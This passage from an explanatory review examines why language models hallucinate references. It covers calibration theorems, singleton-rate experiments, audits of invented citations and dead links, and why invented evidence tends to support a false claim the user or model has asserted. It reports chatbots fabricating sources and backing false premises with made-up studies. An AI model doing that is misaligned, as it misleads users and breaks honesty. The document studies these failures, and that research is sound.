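Kalai and colleagues reached a similar bound with a different argument, which also covers prompts and answers such as "I don't know". They start with a task that seems easier than generating text, deciding whether a given text is valid. Spelling follows patterns, which makes "Greatings. How kan eye help?" easy to reject, but a false birthday for a stranger is hard to reject because no pattern connects names with dates. They argue that generating valid text is harder than judging it because a generator has to decide whether each possible answer is valid.

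To make this precise, they define a test. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the source of the training text, and the other half are errors drawn at random from the set E of all plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and rejects it otherwise. Without prompts, the result is

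error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that it misjudges. |V| is the number of valid statements. δ now stands for miscalibration, measured as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the items it accepts and their total probability in the training source.

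The factor of two arises because the test is half valid statements and half errors. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 10% of the errors, or 5% of the test. It gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of its output. Suppose it also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training source, or another 5% of the test. A calibrated model then gives about 10% of its output to items it rejects. Nearly all of that output is errors, because there are relatively few valid statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. In total, the model misjudges 10% of the test, and about 20% of its output is false.

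Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If a model gave the accepted items too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number and rescaling the rest would lower its loss. Training that works properly should already have made such an easy improvement.

For arbitrary facts, the authors consider a set of prompts, such as requests for particular people's birthdays. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. A singleton is now a prompt that the text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of such prompts divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

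error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. For birthdays it is 364. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur once, the paper expects a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is the rounded version. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees about 18%, and with one million it guarantees about 8%.

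A model may well reproduce a singleton correctly, such as a birthday that appeared in only one obituary. Singletons matter because they indicate how many people's birthdays are missing from the text, and the model has to guess those.

Both proofs assume that the training text contains only valid statements, and a model trained on it still generates false ones. Real training text also contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further.

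The proofs don't depend on next-token prediction either. Kalai and colleagues argue that, from a purely statistical point of view, starting an address that can't be finished correctly isn't the root cause of invented web addresses, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be written as next-token probabilities. In a perfect token-by-token generator, the probability of starting an address would already reflect the chance of finishing it correctly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* accepts that real networks may still start addresses they can't finish correctly, because their computation is limited. This can add errors, but preventing it would not remove the errors that come from missing facts.

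### Experiments that change the singleton rate

If the theorems apply in practice, changing how often facts occur in the training text should change how often a model invents facts. Miao and Kearns tested this in their film experiment. They repeated each true statement a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few items very large values and most items small ones. By adjusting the distribution's shape, they varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. The share of false output rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, reaching about half when the rate was 100%.

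The theorem's bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and Miao and Kearns found that the two rose together. Their result is therefore compatible with the theorem, even though a singleton rate of 100% would, without that subtraction, imply that nearly all the output was false. The result also shows that the singleton rate alone is a poor estimate of how much a particular model will invent.

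They also ran a version with neural networks. They wrote 10,000 artificial biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, in several different wordings. They then continued training four existing models, two from Google's T5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, on samples of these biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and invented less when fewer biographies were singletons.

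Miao and Kearns also tested T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed at about its earlier level. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained higher. They suggest that the repetition made the model overconfident about a few facts, so that it produced those facts more often and uncertain statements less often.

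In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages improved none of the four models. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the smaller figure is probably more relevant.

Like the earlier change to the transition counts, these results are hard to reconcile with step 3. The contrast between T5 and GPT-2 is further evidence that the counts alone do not determine a model's output. Miao and Kearns treat the theorem only as a guide to the direction of the effects, because its exact coefficients varied widely between models and datasets. Their models are small and old, and they didn't test whether the effects hold for other kinds of facts, such as references.

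### Innovation and the size of the training text

The theorem might not constrain a model that is badly calibrated, or one whose developers collected so much text that little is missing. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine both possibilities within Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training text. The web-address model has an innovation rate of 4/9, and a copying machine has a rate of zero.

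In this framework, innovation and hallucination are almost the same thing. If the training text is entirely true, every false statement lies outside it, so a model that hallucinates must also innovate. For the converse, let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements, true or false. All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so any unseen statement to which the model gives some probability has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, which is tiny. A model that innovates therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated.

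The same reasoning limits the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

where δ is again the chance that the bound fails. If 30% of a model's output is new and K/|U| is one in a million, then with 99% confidence almost all of that 30% is false. A model cannot escape by spreading its guesses thinly, because most of them will be false, or by betting heavily on one guess, because that guess is probably false too.

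The paper also improves on a second version of Kalai and Vempala's bound, which assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true but not that they are equally likely to turn up. That version subtracts a term that grows with the number of documents. Once there are more than about |U|/K documents, the bound guarantees nothing, which could misleadingly suggest that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove the term without assuming that unseen statements are equally likely to turn up. A larger training text can still make a model innovate less, but almost all of the remaining innovation is false.

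Das and Srivastava's results are weaker when stated in terms of missing facts, because converting missing facts to innovation requires dividing by K + 1. With a million possible facts, a missing share of 0.2 guarantees a hallucination rate of only about 0.0000002, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The original theorem is much stronger wherever all its assumptions hold. The new one is mainly useful when the innovation rate itself is known.

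Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on counting models. With artificial biographies of the kind Miao and Kearns used, every new statement the models generated was false. A second test used 2,350 short customer reviews and models that used the previous one to six words as context. The researchers and four commercial language models judged whether each output could be a review, and the share that failed closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about facts, though, because a text can pass as a review even if the product doesn't exist.

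The near-equivalence depends heavily on the regularity assumption. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that this assumption leaves almost no probability for unseen true statements, which would make scientific discovery impossible for any model. They instead assume a limited set of candidate statements that the training text makes plausible without settling whether they are true. Under their assumption, singletons allow for more discoveries as well as more falsehoods. In experiments with chemical formulas and DNA, models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries, but the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

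So the singleton rate is better understood as a measure of how much a well-calibrated model generates that is not in its training text. How much of this new material is false depends on the subject. A new chemical formula is more likely to be right than an invented birthday, which is almost always wrong.

### Why references are a puzzle

Kalai and Vempala write in their abstract that references to books and articles tend to appear more than once in training text, so there is "no statistical reason" why pretraining should lead a model to invent them. This qualifies the theorems above, which on their own seem to settle the matter against step 3.

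This follows from their bound, which applies separately to each type of fact, so a high singleton rate for people's lunches does not affect the bound for references. If almost every reference in the training text occurs several times, the singleton rate for references is close to zero, few references are missing from the text, and calibration does not require a model to invent any. Kalai and Vempala argue that this is probably true of references because publications are a form of advertising. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several online indexes.

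A defender of the four-step argument can fairly use this qualification. The best-known theorem that derives hallucination from training-text frequencies does not explain the kind of hallucination the argument is about, so we can't cite it to explain invented references. But the qualification doesn't prove step 3, since a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of invention, including invention from conditional frequencies.

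The singleton rate for references may not be as low as Kalai and Vempala suggest. They reasoned about what one would expect and did not count references. They also note that developers work hard to remove duplicates from training text, which could raise the rate. Their reasoning is less convincing for web addresses, because many pages have few links pointing to them. It also concerns whether a paper exists, while a user usually wants a paper that supports a particular claim. Training text may mention a paper fifty times without connecting it to that claim. Measurements are needed to determine whether models invent more sources where real ones are rare.

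Even if the singleton rate is low, a model could invent references for at least three other reasons.

The first is limited capacity, which Kalai and Vempala themselves suggest. A model may have many more parameters than there are articles, but it also has to store everything else it learns. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats this as a separate source of error from missing facts. Its example has a table that assigns each of N questions one of K answers at random, so that no pattern can help, and a learner that can store only a limited number of bits. For a million people and 365 possible birthdays, the full table takes about 8.5 million bits. A learner with less memory has to lose some information, and its answers can become unreliable even for birthdays it has seen.

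A model without enough memory to store every fact can treat some false claims as true instead of leaving gaps. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, compare the storage of facts to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never rejects a member, but it saves space by accepting some non-members. With about ten bits per item, it wrongly accepts about 1% of them. If there are a million real references and a billion plausible false ones, the filter would accept about ten million false references, ten times the number of real ones. Guo and Li prove a related result for an idealized learner with limited memory: even with perfect data and optimal training, the most efficient strategy is to be highly confident about some non-facts, rather than to abstain or forget.

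The second reason is a poor fit between the model and the task, for which the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a separate bound. If even the best judge from a family of models misclassifies many items, every model in that family must have a high error rate. The paper's example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Its input tokens are chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets the count right. Both models probably had similar training data, so frequency is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper does not treat limited memory as a separate cause, but a model family too small to store the references would fall under the same bound.

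The third reason is that the user may ask for something that doesn't exist. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. An admission of ignorance is also unlikely at that point, as it is in the middle of a web address. Their theorem doesn't cover such cases because it doesn't include prompts. The 2025 paper includes prompts, but assumes that the training text contains valid replies to the same kinds of prompts that users send. It describes this assumption as unrealistic and predicts more errors where the assumption fails. It also lists unusual prompts as a further cause of error, but has no separate theorem for them.

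The third reason is probably the most important when a user asks for evidence of a false claim. No real study reports that astronauts saw the Great Wall from the Moon, so even a model that had memorized every paper would have no correct one to cite. Its only accurate responses would be to decline or to correct the user. So the frequency of real references in the training text matters less here than how often people answer a request for proof by saying there is none. Capacity and fit are more relevant to cases like Adam Kalai's dissertation, where a correct answer existed and three chatbots failed to give it.

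None of the three reasons establishes the conclusion of the four-step argument. The first two are further evidence that frequency is not the only cause, but neither a shortage of memory nor an unsuitable design supports the claim that the wall is visible.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems leave open the possibility that a language model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is not calibrated in their sense, because it gives no probability to the many valid statements outside its database. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which pretraining pushes towards calibration.

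Post-training can make a model less well calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory that a model can hallucinate less only by giving up some calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training still leaves many hallucinations in place because the usual tests reward guesses.

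The theorems also bound only how often a model produces falsehoods, not which ones. The regularity assumption treats all unseen statements alike, so a paper in which nine astronauts saw the wall counts the same as one in which none did. A calibrated model could cite invented studies against the user's claim half of the time and still satisfy every inequality here. The theorems therefore count against step 3 but don't bear on step 4. To explain why an invented study agrees with the claim, we have to look at the text that comes before the study.

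## How often models invent sources, and whether rarity predicts it

If the counting models are right about frequency, chatbots should invent more sources on obscure subjects than on famous ones, and describe well-known papers more accurately than little-known ones. To test these predictions, researchers first need a way to identify invented sources.

### Telling an invented address from a dead link

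A web address that doesn't work may never have existed, or it may have led to a page that somebody has since deleted. To tell these apart, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, use software that requests the page. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the software looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. They count the address as a dead link if there is a saved copy from any date, since the page once existed, and as invented if there is none.

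The test can overcount inventions because the Wayback Machine has not saved every page. It counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before anyone archived it.

The test can also undercount invented addresses. Some sites return an ordinary page for any address, even an invented one. Others block automated requests, and Rao and colleagues don't treat a blocked request as a failure. To check this decision, they opened 383 blocked addresses in a real browser and classed 99.7% as not dead. But in 84% of cases the browser reached only a paywall or a similar barrier, which shows that the site is running but not that the page exists.

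Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, although they acknowledge that gaps in the archive inflate them. They did not measure how many real pages the archive had missed, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

### Rates in the 2026 audits

Rao and colleagues applied the test to 23,269 addresses that ten commercial systems with web search gave when answering 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The share of apparently invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They left out three other systems whose addresses all seemed to be invented, because this suggested the systems had not really searched the web.

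Deep research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report. The two agents in the audit invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend parts of the addresses it has retrieved, much as the four-address model blends the addresses in its corpus. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. The researchers could not inspect either system to check.

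Rates for models without search are higher, but they depend heavily on what counts as an invention. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI. Naser compared 69,557 references with three scholarly databases and scored each match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. Naser counted references that scored below 80 as hallucinated. By this standard, the rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

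More than half of these supposed hallucinations were probably real papers. They scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had a model with web search check 75 references with scores in that band, it confirmed 71. Lowering the cutoff to 65 changes the range of hallucination rates to 9.3–23.8% and reduces the rate for all ten models together from about 42% to 17%.

Most of the remaining 17% were distorted versions of real titles, at about 13% of all references. Another 2% of references were loosely inspired by real work, and 2.5% resembled nothing in the databases. A reference with the right title but the wrong authors and year scores only 60, so some real papers count as hallucinations even at the lower cutoff. The share of papers that never existed could be anywhere from a few per cent to about 17%.

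Naser also included a condition in which the prompts didn't request references and explicitly told the models not to cite specific papers. None of the 3,030 responses contained a reference. The paper concludes that requests for references cause models to invent them, but this result shows only that the models followed the instruction. They might still cite invented papers unasked if they weren't told not to.

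Other audits give even wider ranges. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 13 models and 40 research fields, and Rao and colleagues put its hallucination rates at between 14% and 95%. Language models don't invent sources at a single rate, so a figure means little without the model, the subject, the definition used and whether the model could search.

### Rarely cited papers and obscure topics

Studies that predate these audits found evidence that models know more about common subjects. Kandpal and colleagues, cited in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that models answered questions more accurately when more pretraining documents were relevant to the answer. Min and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in generated biographies, where, according to Rao and colleagues, 80% of the facts were correct for frequently mentioned subjects and 16% for rare ones.

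*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* tests this on references. It uses a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often the paper's details occur in the training text. GPT-4.1, without search, named five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

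For the real papers, the study measured how similar each reference was to the correct one, with a perfect match scoring 1. Similarity rose roughly with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75), by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations. A second analysis fitted an S-shaped curve and found a turning point at around 90 citations, with little further improvement beyond about 1,200. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* is an earlier analysis of the same 100 references, so its similar results are not independent confirmation.

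Some details also need more repetition than others. GPT-4.1 could often give the title and first author of a paper with few citations, but journal names and page numbers required far more citations, and the year was unreliable even for well-known papers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which had each model generate about 12,000 computer science references, author names were the least accurate detail for every model. The two findings are compatible if models memorize the first author but not the others.

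The correlation doesn't show that rarity causes invention, because the analysis had to omit the 17 invented references, which have no citation counts. A separate comparison of references above and below the median citation count seems to have included them in the rarely cited group, so part of the difference between the groups results from how the references were sorted.

Linardon and colleagues (2025), whose results Naser summarizes, asked GPT-4o for references on mental health. The model fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28–29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. This is probably the clearest evidence that models invent more sources when a subject is rarer, because the disorders belong to the same discipline and the same model produced all the references.

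Naser's own comparison shows a similar pattern. With the stricter cutoff, the rate was 26.6% for AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this to the large amount of AI research freely available online. But the databases may also be responsible, since one of the three is strongest in computer science and biomedicine, so a real engineering paper could be more likely to go unmatched.

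Rao and colleagues also compared 32 fields, and found that 5.4% of web addresses in business and 11.4% in theology did not work. This comparison is of limited use here because it does not separate invented addresses from dead links, and it takes the addresses from the search tools' records instead of the text that the models wrote.

Models also do worse on recent papers, which have had less time to appear in the training text. In Naser's audit, models hallucinated 74.1% of references when the prompt asked for recent work and 55.0% when it asked for foundational work. All ten models did worse on recent work. Both rates are well above the overall 42%, so the overall figure must include other results with a lower rate, probably from a task in which the models chose papers from a list that Naser supplied. Models may therefore hallucinate references more often when recalling papers from memory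 than the overall figure suggests.

*GhostCite* found that the number of invented references rose approximately exponentially with the claimed year of publication. This is a count, not a rate, so part of the increase may reflect a tendency to cite recent papers.

When models cite real papers, they tend to choose famous ones. Algaba and colleagues (2025) examined 274,000 references from GPT-4o and found that only 40–50% existed. Rao and colleagues report that about 90% of the real references were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field.

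Models also repeat real references more often than invented ones. Naser asked each question three times, and found matches in the databases for 88.9% of the references that a model gave at least twice, but for only 28.6% of those it gave once. We would expect this if a model reproduces famous references and samples the rest from many plausible alternatives. Papers from the supplied lists may have exaggerated the difference, because they are real and models would tend to choose them repeatedly. Invented references can also recur. When Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), whom Rao and colleagues cite, asked ChatGPT again for references it had made up, it gave the same titles with different years.

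Like the theorems, this evidence bears on step 3 of the argument but not step 4, because it is about how often models invent sources, not what those sources contain.

### Differences between models on the same papers

Rarity cannot fully explain the rates if models perform differently on equally rare papers. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models the titles and authors of the same 931 real papers, shortening longer author lists to the first author. The models could search the web and had to write each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic details. The table shows the percentage of details they got right.

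| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

All three models did best on famous papers, where they were within two percentage points of one another. On rarely cited papers the gap between the best and worst model was 9 points, and on recent papers it was almost 29. The papers were equally obscure for every model, so the gaps must come from differences between the systems. Search is a likely cause, because Gemini did much better than the others on the recent papers, most of which were too new for any model to have learned about in training.

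Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the drop from famous to recent papers as evidence that models rely on memory even when they can search. Poor search coverage may also explain part of the drop. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026. Its stated knowledge ends in October 2024, so it should not have remembered either group. The researchers think search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers properly. Some of the apparent effect of rarity in the training text therefore comes from rarity on the web.

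Most of the errors were minor. Of the 2,793 entries, 1,372 contained at least one error, and 895 of these had only one or two wrong or missing details. Only 14 entries had three or more details that belonged to a different real paper. Missing details were much more common than fabricated ones, at 10.1% and 1.8% of all details. We can infer little from these results about how often models invent whole papers, because every paper in the test existed and the prompt identified it. A user who asks for proof that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon doesn't identify a real paper for the model to cite.

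Naser's audit is closer to that situation, because the models had to choose the papers themselves. In both comparisons within a model family, the larger model invented sources less often. At the lower cutoff, the rates were 11.8% for Llama 4 Maverick versus 18.0% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and 9.3% for GPT-5-mini versus 17.8% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. If models in the same family learn from similar text, this supports limited capacity as a cause of invention separate from rarity.

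Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini had a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini (16.7%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 (22.8%) did slightly worse than Haiku 3.5 (19.2%). Naser left out the largest models and those specialized in reasoning, so these results may not apply to the best chatbots.

The models answered questions on the same topics, but GPT-5-mini gave about half as many references as Haiku 4.5. The real papers it cited were also better known, with a median of 1,036 citations compared with 362. A model can invent sources less often without knowing any more papers, by giving fewer references or choosing more famous ones.

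### Invented addresses beside correct answers

Models might tend to invent evidence specifically for falsehoods, regardless of rarity. If so, invented sources should mostly accompany false answers. A study by Just Facts, an American policy group that describes itself as a research and educational institute, provides a rough test. *Artificial Ignorance*, an August 2026 article in Issues & Insights by the group's president, describes the study. The group asked paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude 100 multiple-choice questions on public policy and requested the addresses of the sources behind their answers.

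Just Facts judged 74 of the 400 answers to be false. The chatbots gave 419 sources, 104 of which were pages that did not exist. The group found no trace of 86 of these pages, about a fifth of all the sources, in the Internet Archive or on Google.

The article doesn't give the number of missing pages cited in correct answers, but judging by its totals, there were probably some. The chatbots gave about one source per answer, so we would expect the 74 false answers to have about 78 sources in total, fewer than the 86 addresses without a trace. More than half of the 400 answers had a faulty source, such as a missing page or a real page that didn't answer the question. Since only 74 answers were false, at least 127 correct answers had a faulty source.

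These results are evidence against a cause that produces bad sources only for false claims. A cause that favours whatever answer the model has given, true or false, would still fit them.

The study has several weaknesses. Just Facts wrote the questions, decided which answers were correct and classified the sources, and it uses the results to argue that three of the four chatbots are misinformed in a left-wing direction. However, it finalized its plan before submitting any questions, and four outside academics reviewed the study favourably. Some of its judgements about which answers are correct may still be disputable, and changing them would alter the number of faulty sources that accompany true answers.

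We also don't know when the chatbots searched the web, so we can't tell which addresses came from memory. Just Facts put all 100 questions in one spreadsheet, which may have led to more inventions than asking them one at a time. Gemini could not read the file at first and answered questions it had made up.

### What search changes

Early studies of models without search found high rates of invention. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found that only 40–70% of medical web addresses from models without search were valid. Rao and colleagues, who summarize both studies, found invention rates of 3–13% in systems with search. Search probably accounts for much of the difference, but the studies also used different models, questions and definitions, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of search.

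A model with search can still invent an address if it writes the address itself, one token at a time. A system can prevent this by only allowing citations to documents in a fixed collection, but commercial chatbots may also produce addresses from memory. A search engine's index contains some outdated entries, so addresses that came from search results should include a few dead links to pages that once existed. But in the audit by Rao and colleagues, four OpenAI models gave roughly 110 addresses that failed, and none had an archived copy. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 65% of the failed addresses were dead links.

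Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports similar failures in an earlier test of tools that included ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini. The tools fabricated links to news articles and sometimes cited copies of an article instead of the original. Licensing agreements between AI companies and publishers did not guarantee accurate citations.

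When models use search, a larger share of their errors involves real pages that don't support the answer. In the Just Facts study, 77 sources did not answer the question and 15 contradicted the chatbot's answer. Even when a page is real and relevant, the model may not have taken its answer from it. Wallat and colleagues (2024), whom Rao and colleagues cite, found that up to 57% of citations in search-based answers were added to something the model had produced from memory. Checking that a source exists would not detect this.

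Asking a model whether a reference is real is also a poor check. *GhostCite* gave nine models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and their accuracy ranged from 34% to 56%. The most accurate, ERNIE, rejected all 50 invalid references but accepted only 6 of the 50 valid ones.

Looking up the address works much better. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that applies a version of their dead-link test, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses the tool flagged as not working fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of the final addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or did not respond normally. But in a preliminary trial, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses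 remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

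## Why the invented evidence supports the false claim

Step 4 of the argument starts from the fact that the invented study supports the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. But the false claim and the citation can have different causes, and explaining the citation only requires showing why the citation agrees with the chatbot's earlier statements.

### Where the false claim comes from

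Step 1 fits popular errors such as the claim about the wall, which have a high statement frequency. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of how far models imitate human falsehoods. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites it as an early case of larger models doing worse than smaller ones, because they imitated human misconceptions. A larger model can match its training text more closely, including its errors.

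Training models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer has not solved the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes two comparisons in which these reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on TruthfulQA and several other tests. Some of those tests measure ordinary factual recall, so we can't tell how many of the extra hallucinations were popular errors.

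Chatbots can also repeat false claims when reliable text on a topic is scarce, which is known as a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit, tested for this in ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. The company suspected that Russian actors were flooding the web with text for AI systems to absorb. The auditors entered 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation eight times into each chatbot. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as specific claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

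The audit is small and could not rule out that some of the false answers were hallucinations, but none of the responses contained an invented web address. A data void can be deliberate, if a propagandist writes the only pages on a subject. The chatbots were connected to search engines, so where the only pages were false, they still had real pages to cite. A data void can therefore explain why a chatbot accepts a false claim, but not why it invents a source.

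Sometimes a model has the right information and still gives a false answer. In an example from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. According to the paper, training text very often links short distances with walking, and this link outweighs the one between a car wash and a car.

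The paper models answering as two steps. The model identifies a cue in the prompt, such as the distance or the car wash, and then retrieves a relation that goes with it. Each pair of cue and relation has a weight that reflects its frequency in the training text. The theorem says that, approximately,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≥ (weight of shortcut pair / weight of correct pair) × (confidence of shortcut pair / confidence of correct pair)

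where a pair's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. If the pair behind "walk" were 20 times as frequent as the pair behind "drive", and both were equally confident, "walk" would be at least about 20 times as likely.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two cues. According to the paper, that assumption will probably fail where the two cues have often appeared together in training text, because the model can then learn which one matters.

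Its main test has 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out. Eight configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models were given only the description and the two names, and answered wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. When the researchers asked about the deciding facts separately, the models stated the relevant facts correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases they got wrong, depending on the configuration.

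The scientists' fame did not explain the errors, since every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. The paper concludes that the errors depend on the association between a scientist and a particular prize, role or institution, which is closer to conditional frequency than to how often a name occurs. It infers this from the pattern of errors, not from counts of training text.

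Often the false claim comes from the user's question, not from the model. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models frequently accepted false assumptions about subjects such as health and politics.

### How an asserted claim changes what follows

Once the text contains the claim that the wall is visible, the model computes every later token from a text that includes it. People who assert something usually go on to support it, so we should compare two conditional probabilities:

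P(supporting passage | claim asserted) and P(opposing passage | claim asserted)

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 passages about whether the wall is visible from the Moon, of which 800 correctly deny it and 200 assert it. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

| The passage asserts that the wall is | Gives evidence for visibility | Gives evidence against visibility | Gives no evidence | Total |
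|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 120 | 10 | 70 | 200 |
| Not visible | 16 | 400 | 384 | 800 |
| All passages | 136 | 410 | 454 | 1,000 |

After an assertion that the wall is visible, a supporting passage follows with probability 120/200, or 0.6, and an opposing one with probability 10/200, or 0.05. Support is 12 times as likely, even though evidence against visibility is three times as common in the text as a whole. If the user asks for proof, which rules out passages without evidence, the probability of support rises to 120/130, or about 92%. After a denial, evidence against visibility is 25 times as likely as evidence for it.

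A model that matched these frequencies would not favour the claim that the wall is visible, but it would still support the claim whenever the preceding text had asserted it. Step 4 is therefore right that something favours the claim, but the assertion itself can do so through conditional frequency. A frequency explanation thus predicts that invented evidence will fit the claim.

The table only determines whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. The evidence's content can come from common transitions between surnames, years and journal titles, as in the four-address example. The passages don't have to be about the wall, because a neural network can learn from arguments on other subjects that evidence tends to follow claims. That would explain how ChatGPT could support "Nash's newsvendor impossibility theorem", which nobody had written about before.

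By the same reasoning, a model that has just given a correct answer should also tend to support it, if necessary with an invented source. This agrees with the Just Facts study, in which many correct answers came with faulty sources.

The wording around a claim can change the probabilities of what follows. "Many people believe that the wall is visible from the Moon" contains the claim but usually introduces a correction. People who answer questions in writing also often correct the people who asked them. This may partly explain why ChatGPT could reject the Viking landing in Cuba, since the claim came from the user and the reply had not yet endorsed it. Once a reply endorses a claim, a correction is probably much less likely, because writers tend to remove mistakes before publication rather than correct them in the next sentence.

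Preceding text can strongly affect a base model's answer. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, gave 14 base models short texts of unrelated true statements and one falsehood, such as a wrong capital for Australia, and then asked about that fact. Eight were transformers, the standard design for language models, with at least 410 million parameters. Given texts of 31 lines, each of these eight repeated the falsehood at least 94.6% of the time. The rate was about as high for facts the models had got right without the text, so a single line of context outweighed what they had learned in training.

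This effect is partly due to the prompts, which included two worked examples with instructions to answer based only on the text. But the models had not gone through post-training, so rewards for agreeing with users could not have caused it.

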